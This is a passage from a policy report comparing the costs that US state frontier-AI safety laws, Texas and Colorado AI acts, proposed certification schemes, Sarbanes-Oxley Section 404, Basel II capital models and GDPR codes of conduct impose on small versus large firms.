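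Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, and was the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table uses the final texts for California and New York. For Illinois, it combines law firms' summaries with the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

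| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration and fees | No | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
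| Federal rules a firm may follow instead | On incident reporting | On incident reporting | On the whole Act, if they require equivalent audits |

The audits, registration, fees and fines apply only to large developers. One framework should satisfy all three states' laws, so a developer pays most of the cost once. Davis Polk, a law firm, advises companies to reuse their California procedures in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers offer their models everywhere.

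The Illinois audits could also help developers that don't have to buy an audit. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, a large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Smaller developers can read these, whereas the White House accord doesn't require companies to publish their reports.

#### Accepting another regime

The provision in the last row of the table has had little effect so far. When Davis Polk compared the laws, there was no federal standard for reporting AI incidents that New York could accept. A developer that used such a standard would still face a state penalty for failing to meet it, so the provision offers a different way to comply rather than an exemption.

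None of the three laws recognises the European code of practice, but a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, does. Under the bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would meet one of the requirements if it agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article behind the code. An agreement with a federal agency could serve the same purpose. If other states did the same, signing the European code would become more valuable to labs that sell in both the US and Europe, but a small American developer with no European customers would gain little.

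#### Experience so far

California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the state's first summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose how these work, and public bodies check the disclosures. The report treats some questions as open, including which companies the law should cover.

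It also urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under the current narrow definition, a developer whose model hacks another company but injures nobody may have nothing to report unless the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. This makes incident reporting less burdensome for a small frontier developer than it sounds.

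*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The fines are small for the firms they apply to. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue, while the European maximum is 3%. Several violations could add up to a larger fine, but the lab would probably still worry more about bad publicity.

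### What two invented developers owe

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and has revenue of $300 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028. During 2028 it has only the shorter list of duties, because the laws use the previous year's revenue. On 1 January 2029 it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states. It then needs a published framework with no grace period, although it will have seen its revenue approaching the threshold. Illinois gives it 90 days, until about 1 April, to hire an auditor.

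If a larger company had bought the developer in 2028, its status could have changed at once, because the buyer's revenue would count too.

The other developer is a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors. It spends $420 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $20 million from its first customers. Its model may be more capable than the growing company's, but it has the duties in the middle column below until its revenue passes $500 million.

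| Duty of a developer with a frontier model | Revenue last year of $500 million or less | Revenue last year above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Independent audit in Illinois | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees in New York and Illinois | No | Yes |
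| State fines for breaking these duties | No | Yes |

New York's original law would have treated the start-up as large because it had spent more than $100 million on computing. In Europe, where only computing power matters at first, it would have to assess and reduce systemic risk, and could face a fine of up to €15 million. The start-up therefore has nearly all of a frontier lab's duties in Europe but very few in America.

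### Whom the revenue threshold protects

The case for a revenue threshold is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If the duties imposed on large developers cost $5 million a year, they would take 25% of revenue at a firm earning $20 million and 1% at a firm earning $500 million. A $500 million threshold would therefore limit the cost to about 1% of revenue for every firm that has to pay it. It also lets a newcomer release a frontier model and find customers before it needs a compliance department.

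The established labs bear the compliance costs and their smaller rivals don't, which is the reverse of what the raising-rivals'-costs theory requires. OpenAI has still endorsed the approach. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company sees the three laws as the basis for a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism". Its more likely motive is to avoid complying with many different state laws.

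The threshold could also harm competition by discouraging growth. Brookings reports a worry that companies will limit their training runs or arrange their business to stay just under a threshold, as some American companies did to avoid rules on financial controls. A developer with a 20% profit margin needs $25 million in extra sales to recover $5 million in compliance costs, so it would make more profit on revenue of $499 million than on $520 million. A company that doubles its sales every year would pass through this range in weeks and has little reason to hold back. The incentive to stay below the threshold is stronger for a developer whose sales have levelled off.

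#### Danger without revenue

The main objection to revenue thresholds is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's revenue. California's legislators partly accepted this. They wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but said that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

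The start-up in the example is at the frontier and could easily afford to comply. Compliance at $5 million a year would be about 1.2% of what it spent on training. Revenue is a poor measure of what such a firm can afford because it leaves out investors' money. New York's abandoned spending test would have covered the start-up but not ordinary small businesses, since few of those can spend $100 million on computing. The spending test would have prevented entrenchment almost as well as the revenue threshold and left a smaller gap in safety.

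Revenue is a practical measure because companies already calculate it for their accounts. Computing costs are easier to disguise, for example when a cloud company invests in a start-up by giving it free use of its chips. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Its instructions are to keep the "large" category for "well-resourced" developers and to prefer simple tests that outsiders can verify. It could recommend adding investment or spending to the revenue test and still keep the category for well-resourced developers.

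The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the computing threshold of 10^26 operations by 2027, and over 200 by 2030. As the number grows, the threshold will become less effective at separating the most capable models from the rest, and the revenue threshold will decide which developers have the main duties. A developer can also distil a highly capable model into a small one that falls below the computing threshold. New York dropped its rule on distilled models when it adopted California's definitions.

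The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly. That definition would more closely match the danger a model poses, but could cost a mid-sized developer more. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, but would have to test the finished model to learn its capabilities. If the tests cost $200,000, it might have to spend that much to find out that the law doesn't apply to it.

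### A defence for firms that follow a framework

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 (HB 149), which has applied since 1 January 2026, has no revenue or computing threshold. It bans firms from developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. The attorney general must first give a firm 60 days to fix the problem, and has to prove that the firm intended the harm. The fine for a violation that can't be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

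The Act protects a firm that discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review qualifies if the firm substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised risk framework. The attorney general therefore has to prove the violation, and in practice the firm then has to produce evidence for its defence.

#### What NIST's framework asks of ten people

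NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as free, voluntary guidance. It lists 72 desired outcomes under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 profile for generative AI adds more than 200 suggested actions. Firms choose the parts that fit their products, and NIST doesn't certify the result.

A ten-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would govern the risk by naming someone responsible and writing a short policy. It would map the risk by listing who uses the software and who could suffer from a mistake. It would measure how often the software ranks equally qualified men and women differently, and manage the problem by fixing or withdrawing the software. It would also have to keep records of all this as evidence.

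If two employees who each cost $200,000 a year spend a quarter of their time on this work, and a lawyer charges $30,000, the programme costs $130,000 a year. That is 6.5% of revenue for a firm that earns $2 million.

The programme's legal benefit may be much smaller than its cost. If it cuts the annual chance of a $200,000 fine by two percentage points, it saves the firm $4,000 a year on average. The firm would then need another reason to pay for it, such as a customer that insists on it. But if a court counts each affected person as a separate violation, 100 violations could bring the fine to $20 million, and the same reduction in risk would save up to $400,000 a year on average.

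Texas also gives this protection to a firm that discovers the violation through its own testing or user feedback, even if it follows no framework. The ten-person firm could therefore set up a complaints address and test its software regularly. This makes the Texas defence less of a burden on small firms than the length of NIST's documents suggests. However, "substantially complies" is vague, so a firm that relies on the framework may still need a lawyer to tell it how much compliance is enough.

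#### Colorado's abandoned defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 relied more on recognised frameworks. It would have required firms that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A firm that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The firm would have had to prove that it met these conditions.

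Some businesses with fewer than 50 employees would not have needed a risk-management programme if they only used AI systems, but a ten-person firm that developed one had no similar exemption.

The Act never took effect. Colorado first postponed it from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court then blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a lawsuit was pending. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter regime.

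Colorado's new law covers automated technology used for "consequential decisions" about people. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights when the technology materially influences such a decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The law also removes the protection for firms that follow NIST's framework or ISO 42001, according to GLACIS (2026), which sells compliance services.

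This is probably a good exchange for most small firms, because they lose a defence along with the broad duty that made it necessary. But firms that prepared early lose out. If a ten-person developer spent $130,000 to be ready for June 2026, it prepared for a duty that no longer exists. A frontier lab might have spent more with little effect on its budget. Repeated changes to a law are therefore another fixed cost, and small firms can sometimes avoid it only by taking the risk of preparing late.

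### Certification by private bodies

Under a third kind of proposal, a developer would pay a private organisation to certify its model and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. California's SB 813 of 2025, which didn't pass that year, would have set up voluntary certification by organisations chosen by the attorney general. In the bill's original form, a developer sued over an injury or damaged property could have defended itself by showing that it held a certificate, which is much easier than showing that it had been careful.

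Suppose certification costs $300,000 and preparing for it costs another $100,000. That is 13% of revenue for a ten-person model maker that earns $3 million.

The protection is also worth less to a small firm than to a frontier lab. If a firm worth $5 million has a 1% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit, and a certificate halves that chance, its owners' expected saving is $25,000 rather than $100,000, because they can't lose more than the company. A lab with the same chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit saves $10 million, so it would buy the certificate at prices the small firm would not pay.

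If it stayed out, the small firm could then lose customers to certified models and pay more for insurance. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by basing fees on revenue or simplifying the procedure for less capable models. They could also let application builders rely on their suppliers' certificates.

Competition between certifiers would lower prices, but it might also lower standards, because developers choose whom to pay and the largest labs would be the most valuable customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that private certifiers need government approval and that the government must be able to act when they fail. Illinois limits the conflict of interest in its audits by banning financial ties between auditor and developer, as well as payment that depends on the result.

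The idea has since reached Congress in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026. The draft includes a system of independent verification organisations, which LawAI describes as companies that would audit developers under the supervision of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from the organisation Fathom says the draft builds on a model Fathom developed.

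### Small developers in the federal bills

The draft Great American AI Act uses California's definitions, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, so most smaller developers would not have to meet its main duties. By early December 2026, Congress also had three stricter proposals: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator for frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. Most application builders would have no direct duties under such a system, but a start-up with a very capable model could need government permission to release it.

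None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a frontier developer might have to follow those too. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That cost would depend on the damage a model does, and a small frontier developer would have less money to pay it.

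## Financial regulation: internal controls and bank capital models

AI laws and codes are too new for anyone to have measured how they affect firms of different sizes. Financial regulators have used similar instruments for more than twenty years, and economists have studied the results. American rules on companies' financial controls combined a size threshold with a privately written framework and, later, optional guidance. An international banking accord let each bank choose between a standard formula and its own risk model, which was expensive to build.

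### Section 404 and a privately written framework

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also send it. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on the controls too.

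The Act didn't define good controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, told managers to judge their controls against a suitable, recognised framework. It didn't require a particular one, but it confirmed that the 1992 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) was suitable. COSO is a private body backed by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Most American companies adopted its framework, so following a private body's advice became the usual way to meet a legal duty.

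COSO described sound controls, but managers still had to decide how much evidence they needed to show that theirs were sound. A company with 500 controls could test all of them, or only the 50 whose failure might let a serious error through. The most detailed instructions were in Auditing Standard No. 2, which the accounting profession's regulator had written for auditors, but many managers followed it too. According to comments reported in the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), this probably led to excessive testing and documentation. For companies whose outside shareholders held at least $75 million in shares, surveys put the early cost of Section 404 at between $860,000 and $5.4 million each.

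This looks like the overcompliance that Calfee and Craswell's theory predicts for vague duties. Managers also knew that an auditor would check their controls against the stricter text.

### The optional guidance of 2007

In June 2007 the SEC published guidance for managers on evaluating their internal controls. Managers should first assess whether the controls address the risk of a material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to investors, and then gather the most evidence where that risk is highest. The SEC also added a "non-exclusive safe-harbor" to its rules, under which an evaluation that followed the guidance would satisfy the law, though other methods could too. That summer it approved Auditing Standard No. 5, which let auditors drop unnecessary procedures and fit their work to the size of the company.

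Three commenters said the guidance lacked specific criteria for showing compliance, and two of them thought it might come to be seen as the only acceptable method. Consumer groups had the opposite concern. They expected managers to claim protection for poor evaluations. The SEC replied that companies with a working method didn't have to change it, and that the guidance was specific enough for companies to show they had followed it.

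Companies widely used the guidance. The SEC's *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404* (2009) is a staff analysis of a survey that drew 3,138 responses from finance executives. Nearly all respondents who answered an optional set of questions about the guidance had used it.

Companies of different sizes also began to divide their assessment effort more similarly. Before the reforms, the smallest companies spent 19% of it on testing whether controls worked, and the largest spent 35%. Afterwards the figures were 23% and 37%, and the companies expected 30% and 39% the following year. The staff thought the guidance had clarified what mattered. The figures are also consistent with the fear that an optional text would lead companies to follow a single pattern, although the groups were small and their membership changed from year to year.

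### What compliance cost companies of different sizes

The survey's cost figures cover audit fees for the controls, outside consultants, the company's own labour and other expenses. The table shows companies that complied with both parts of Section 404, grouped by public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold).

| Public float | Mean cost before the 2007 reforms | Mean cost after | Median before | Median after |
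|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | $769,000 | $690,000 | $579,000 | $439,000 |
| $75 million to $700 million | $1.09 million | $1.01 million | $781,000 | $696,000 |
| Over $700 million | $5.04 million | $3.99 million | $2.45 million | $1.99 million |

The average large company saved about $1.06 million a year, or 21%. The average small company saved $79,000, or 10%, but that drop could easily be due to chance because there were only 50 small companies in the earlier group and 83 in the later one. For the middle group, the fall in the median was statistically significant but the fall in the mean wasn't.

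Compliance took a much larger share of assets at small companies. In their first year under both parts of the law, companies with a float of $50 million to $150 million spent 0.79% of their assets on compliance, against 0.14% for those above $700 million. After four or more years, the figures were 0.59% and 0.08%. The gap therefore shrank in percentage points, as the SEC staff pointed out, but grew as a ratio, from less than six times to more than seven. The staff also found a roughly similar pattern in ordinary audit fees, so part of the gap comes from being a small listed company, regardless of the rules.

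First-time compliers give a cleaner view of the reforms because they can't have learned from earlier attempts of their own. Among those with a float of $50 million to $150 million, the average total compliance cost was $755,000 before the reforms and $760,000 after. The cost of auditing their controls fell from $228,000 to $161,000. A rise in their own labour costs seems to have cancelled out that saving, although the rise wasn't statistically significant.

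The guidance and the new auditing standard arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. In survey responses about the guidance alone, 48% of small companies, 30% of medium-sized ones and 45% of large ones said it had cut their costs, and almost all the others saw little or no effect. Among large companies, 67% said the auditing standard had saved them money. The mandatory auditing standard therefore probably cut costs at least as much as the optional guidance.

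The companies estimated these costs themselves, and the staff valued every hour of internal labour at $121. The companies below $75 million were unusual, since they had either volunteered for the auditor's opinion or been larger in the past.

Section 404 also had benefits, but the survey could measure them only as opinions. Of the executives who responded, 73% said it had improved their company's controls and 48% said it had made fraud easier to prevent or detect. Most of those who compared the costs with the benefits still thought the costs were greater. The staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of company accounts, who generally valued the disclosures. They tended to think the benefit depended more on a company's complexity and industry than on its size, but agreed that rules based on complexity would probably be impractical.

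### Life around the $75 million line

Companies with a public float of $75 million or more had to comply with Section 404 from November 2004. The SEC repeatedly gave smaller companies more time. Their managers had to report from December 2007, but the SEC kept postponing the deadline for the auditor's opinion. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recorded another six-month postponement in October 2009. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's opinion. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404's Effect on Financial Reporting Quality* (Agulnik, 2010) described the worry behind this exemption that the cost would make small companies leave the stock market or never join it.

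The delays created a natural experiment. A company with a float of $80 million is much like one with $70 million, but at first only the larger one had to comply. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of the threshold, concentrating on those with floats between $50 million and $100 million. He also looked at foreign companies below $700 million, which could delay the auditor's opinion. Section 404 made companies report their earnings more conservatively, as its designers had hoped. But it also imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

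As a rough illustration, suppose a company with a float of $80 million expects to pay $760,000 a year in compliance costs indefinitely. If investors discount future costs at 10% a year, those payments are worth $7.6 million today, or almost a tenth of the float. The company's managers would have good reason to look for a way to get below the threshold at which those costs apply.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that some managers kept their companies small to stay exempt. They compared companies below the threshold with companies that had to comply, all fairly small, between June 2003 and December 2005. The exempt companies cut their net investment in buildings, equipment and acquisitions, paid more cash to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases, and reduced the number of shares that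 outsiders held.

The SEC tested a company's float on only one day a year, the last trading day of its second financial quarter. In that quarter, companies below the threshold disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, apparently to push their share price down for the test. Gao and colleagues found that these incentives were weaker for companies further from the threshold, and that the tactics seemed to work, because companies that used them were more likely to be below the threshold the next year. The researchers couldn't tell whether managers were saving shareholders' money or protecting perks that better controls might have exposed.

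A study like Iliev's has to allow for this behaviour, since a company that has worked to stay below the line differs from one that just happens to be there. Compliance bills also understate what a threshold costs because of this behaviour, since a company that never buys a new factory in order to remain exempt has no compliance bill.

### Basel II and the price of a model

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has set international minimum levels since 1988. Its second accord, Basel II (2004), required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 100% therefore needed €8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% needed €4.

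Banks could determine a loan's risk weight in two ways. Under the standardised approach, the weight depended on the loan's category, and most business loans without an outside credit rating got 100%. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank that had its supervisor's approval estimated how likely each borrower was to default and put the result into the Committee's formula. Safe loans usually required less capital under this approach than under the standardised one.

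A model cost much the same whether a bank used it on a thousand loans or a million. The yearly saving grew with the amount lent, so a model paid for itself only above a certain size:

break-even loan book = yearly cost of the model ÷ (capital saved per euro lent × extra yearly cost of capital).

Suppose a model costs €5 million a year and cuts the capital requirement from 8% to 4%, and that shareholders' money costs six percentage points more than deposits. A bank then needs about €2.1 billion in loans to break even on the model. A bank with €20 billion in loans would save €48 million a year, or €43 million after paying for the model, while a bank with €500 million would save €1.2 million and lose €3.8 million overall.

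Small banks also lacked data. If 1% of business borrowers default each year, a bank with 100,000 of them sees 1,000 defaults, while a bank with 300 sees three, too few to show which kinds of borrower are risky. The accord also devoted 51 paragraphs to the minimum requirements for using a model, according to *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006).

The large bank pays a fixed sum, which lowers its cost on every further loan. The fixed cost keeps the small bank from getting the same saving, but the small bank pays no more than before, so this differs from raising rivals' costs. A fixed cost that lowers running costs can therefore affect prices even if it drives nobody out of the market.

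### How the choice could make small banks riskier

In the final version of Hakenes and Schnabel's model, published in 2011, one large bank competes for deposits with many small banks, each in its own local market. Any bank can make safe loans or risky ones. The risky loans pay more if they succeed but less on average. A bank's owners may still prefer them, because depositors bear much of the loss if the loans fail.

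A hypothetical bank lends €100, using €92 from depositors and €8 of capital. Safe loans always repay €115. Risky loans repay €116 with a probability of 95% and nothing otherwise. If depositors receive 3% interest, the bank owes them €94.76. Safe loans then leave the bank €20.24, slightly more than the €20.18 that risky loans leave on average. At 6%, the bank owes €97.52, and safe loans leave €17.48, slightly less than the risky loans' average of €17.56. Higher deposit rates make safe lending less attractive relative to risky lending because a bank with safe loans always pays the interest, while a bank with risky loans avoids paying it when the loans fail.

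The most that the bank can pay per euro of deposits before it prefers risky loans is

[p₁ ÷ (p₁ − p₂)] × (p₁y₁ − p₂y₂) ÷ (1 − α),

where p₁ is the probability that safe loans succeed, y₁ is what they then repay per euro lent, p₂ and y₂ are the same for risky loans, and α is the required share of capital. With the figures above this comes to about 1.043, or an interest rate of 4.3%. A higher capital requirement raises the limit.

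Now suppose the large bank adopts its own model, which requires 4% capital for safe loans and 12% for risky ones. If shareholders expect an 18% return, the bank's limit rises to nearly 15%. It can fund safe loans more cheaply, and switching to risky ones would require more capital than before. So it offers depositors a better rate and wins customers from the small banks, whose limit is still 4.3%.

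A small bank can keep its deposit rate below its limit and shrink, or pay depositors more and make risky loans. Depositors foresee the riskier lending and want compensation for it, but the bank may still be better off if it wins back enough of them. Hakenes and Schnabel proved that when only the large bank adopts a model, small banks turn to risky lending at a lower level of competition than when every bank uses the standard rule. If the regulator had already set the standard requirement at its best level, the option to adopt a model always leads small banks to take more risk.

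In the theory, if every bank has to use a risk model and the fixed cost is modest, small banks take less risk than under the standard rule, and some may even gain customers. The harm comes from leaving the choice to each bank when only large banks can afford the model. That also gives large banks a reason to lobby for a complicated approach, because they gain most when few competitors can adopt it.

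The result depends partly on the model's simplicity. Banks choose between only two levels of risk. If they had more levels to choose from, the large bank might become safer while small ones became riskier, so total risk could rise or fall. The model also excludes new banks entering the market. Hakenes and Schnabel suggested that small banks could share rating systems and pool their data, which would spread the fixed cost without a merger, although banking secrecy laws might make this difficult.

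### What the banks' models left out

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans to study what happened when German banks introduced the model-based approach. The data suggest that banks systematically underreported risk, and that those with more to gain did so more, whereas Hakenes and Schnabel's theory assumes truthful reporting. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones, which supports the theory's account of competition but not its prediction that small banks take more risk.

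In a working paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates were below actual default rates by between 0.5 and 1 percentage points, a large error for business loans. Under the accord's formula, with standard assumptions about a loan's length and the loss after a default, a default probability of 0.5% gives a risk weight of about 70%, and a probability of 1% gives about 92%. A bank that reports 0.5% when the true probability is 1% therefore holds about €5.60 of capital per €100 lent instead of €7.40.

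Honest mistakes could explain some of this, because a model built on good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* gives evidence that they don't explain all of it. Loans that banks made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights, but they defaulted more often and carried higher interest rates. If the banks had believed their own estimates, they would have had little reason to charge those borrowers more.

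The large banks therefore had an advantage both because they could spread the cost of a model over more loans and because they could skew its results in their favor. A small bank on the standard formula was far less able to do the latter, because the regulator had fixed most of the risk weights.

### Floors under the models

Later reforms kept the models but limited what banks could gain from them. Basel III, which the Committee began to agree in 2010, added a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital relative to a bank's total exposures that the bank can't lower by reporting safer loans. In 2017 the Committee also agreed on an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025.

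In the earlier example, the standard requirement was €8 per €100 and the model cut it to €4. With the full floor, the bank needs at least €5.80, so the model saves €2.20 instead of €4. This removes almost half of the large bank's advantage and raises the break-even loan book from €2.1 billion to about €3.8 billion, assuming the model still costs €5 million a year. A bank with €3 billion in loans would have gained from a model before the floor but would lose money on one afterwards. The floor reduces the gap between the largest and smallest banks, but it makes models harder to justify for mid-sized banks.

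In a research brief, Behn, Haselmann and Vig doubted that Basel III's added complexity would make banking more stable, and favoured simpler, more transparent rules. In their 2025 research review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, they again pointed to the advantages of simple measures such as leverage ratios. They also found that banks had less discretion when their supervisors were more distant. However, national regulators may resist stricter rules because they also want their banks to compete well abroad.

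### What carries over to AI

Like the SEC's 2007 guidance, the European code offers one accepted way to meet a vague duty and leaves others open. The American experience suggests that most firms will use such a text and that the largest will save the most money. But large American companies could cut waste because they had spent the three years before the guidance testing their controls too much. AI developers got the European code before their duties began, so much of any saving will come from work they never started, and a before-and-after survey can't detect that.

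Basel II is a closer parallel when an optional method lowers the cost of each additional product. Signing the European code generally doesn't do that, although its exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe" models comes close. If regulators gave signatories faster approval for every new release, a frontier lab with ten releases a year would gain far more than a mid-sized developer with one. Small developers could reduce the gap by sharing test results and tools, much as Hakenes and Schnabel proposed for banks. Without such sharing, they might take more risk, like the small banks in the theory, but that depends on whether AI developers compete on safety at all.

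The size threshold in Section 404 is a warning for the American AI laws, which set their threshold at $500 million in revenue. But the Section 404 threshold is unusually easy to manipulate because it depends on the share price on one day, which a company can lower by releasing bad news. A year's revenue is harder to reduce, though a developer could still delay signing a large contract until January. Its investors would probably object if it gave up much growth to avoid an audit, but shareholders of small listed companies presumably had the same interest, and some of those companies cut investment anyway.

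AI has nothing like the accounting profession that carried out Section 404 audits. Auditors had examined company accounts for generations before 2002, and when their work on controls proved too expensive, one change to their standard applied to every listed company that needed their opinion. AI evaluators have no common standard to change. A small developer that buys an evaluation can't be sure that a regulator or customer will accept it, and two evaluators may test different things for the same price.

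Banks and their supervisors also agree on what a loss is. A borrower either repays or defaults, usually within a few years, and a large bank has thousands of borrowers. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could therefore compare what banks predicted with what happened, and find an error of less than one percentage point. A frontier lab that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at one in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten, and decades without an accident would provide little evidence of the error. Labs that assess their own models have at least as much reason as banks to report low risks, and outsiders have much less chance of catching them. Bank regulators eventually limited the damage by using the standard formula to set a floor for every bank's model, but no AI regulator has such a formula.

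## Privacy regulation: approved codes, safe harbours and market concentration

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, allows for codes of conduct that closely resemble the European AI code. Industries can write these codes, and firms may join them to help show they obey the law. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The United States has run privacy safe harbours since before the GDPR. Economists have measured how markets changed after the GDPR took effect, but these studies cover the law rather than the codes.

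### Few codes, and mostly large members

A trade association usually writes a GDPR code of conduct, a national data protection authority approves it, and an accredited body monitors the private firms that join. According to the translation in ODO 24's *Article 40 GDPR*, governments and regulators should encourage codes that take account of small firms' needs. A regulator that fines a member must consider the firm's adherence to the code, according to the EU Cloud Code of Conduct website. The AI Act likewise requires the Commission to take commitments under the AI code into account when it sets a fine.

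In July 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, the European Commission knew of only two EU-wide codes of conduct, both for cloud services, and six national ones. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, keeps the official register, *Codes of conduct*. By mid-2026 it listed at least 24 codes, three of them EU-wide. Some of the increase is probably due to late registration, because authorities had accredited monitoring bodies for several of these codes before 2024. The register includes a Polish code for small medical facilities and a Danish one for parish councils.

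According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the European commissioner Neelie Kroes hoped to have a cloud code by mid-2014. The EU Cloud Code launched in May 2021. Kroes attributed part of the delay to changes in privacy law.

Businesses told the Commission that the main obstacles were slow approval, unresponsive authorities and burdensome requirements, such as setting up a monitoring body. SCOPE Europe's *Call for Evidence by the European Commission on GDPR* (2024) adds that authorities' fees for processing a code can be prohibitive, and that smaller companies often don't know codes exist. SCOPE Europe monitors the EU Cloud Code, so it has an interest in seeing more codes, but others also complained to the Commission about delays.

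In November 2026, the public register of the EU Cloud Code of Conduct had 36 entries from 23 providers. SAP alone had ten. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Alibaba's cloud business were also on it, along with a few much smaller companies such as Epignosis and Fabasoft. The EU Cloud Code of Conduct charges these fees:

| Type of member | Yearly membership | Vote | First declaration, per family of services | Yearly renewal, per family |
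|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | €1,500 | No | €4,000 | €3,000 |
| Mid-sized company | €5,000 | No | €4,000 | €3,000 |
| Full member | €15,000 | Yes | €4,000 | €3,000 |

Under the EU Cloud Code of Conduct price list, a small provider with one family of services pays €4,500 a year after its first year, or about 0.2% of revenue if it earns €2 million. A provider with ten families and €10 billion in revenue pays €45,000, which is less than 0.001%. The discount for small firms narrows this gap, but firms that take it have no vote in the members' assembly, which sets the membership fees. A small company can join the assembly and vote if it pays the full fee.

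The fees are probably too low to explain why so few small companies take part, and gathering the evidence is likely to cost more. Every service on the register relies at least partly on audits that its provider had already bought for other purposes and that the monitoring body can reuse. A large cloud company has such audits because its business customers ask for them. A ten-person company without any would have to document everything from scratch.

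Another optional tool under the GDPR has reached small firms more easily. In 2021 the European Commission published standard contract clauses for companies that hire someone else to handle personal data. The clauses are free, and companies can use them without approval. The Commission reports that their users are mainly small and medium-sized companies, while larger ones tend to prefer their own wording. Free templates therefore seem to attract smaller firms, and paid membership larger ones. This suggests that the documentation form attached to the European AI code may help small model makers more than signing the code would.

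### American safe harbours for children's privacy

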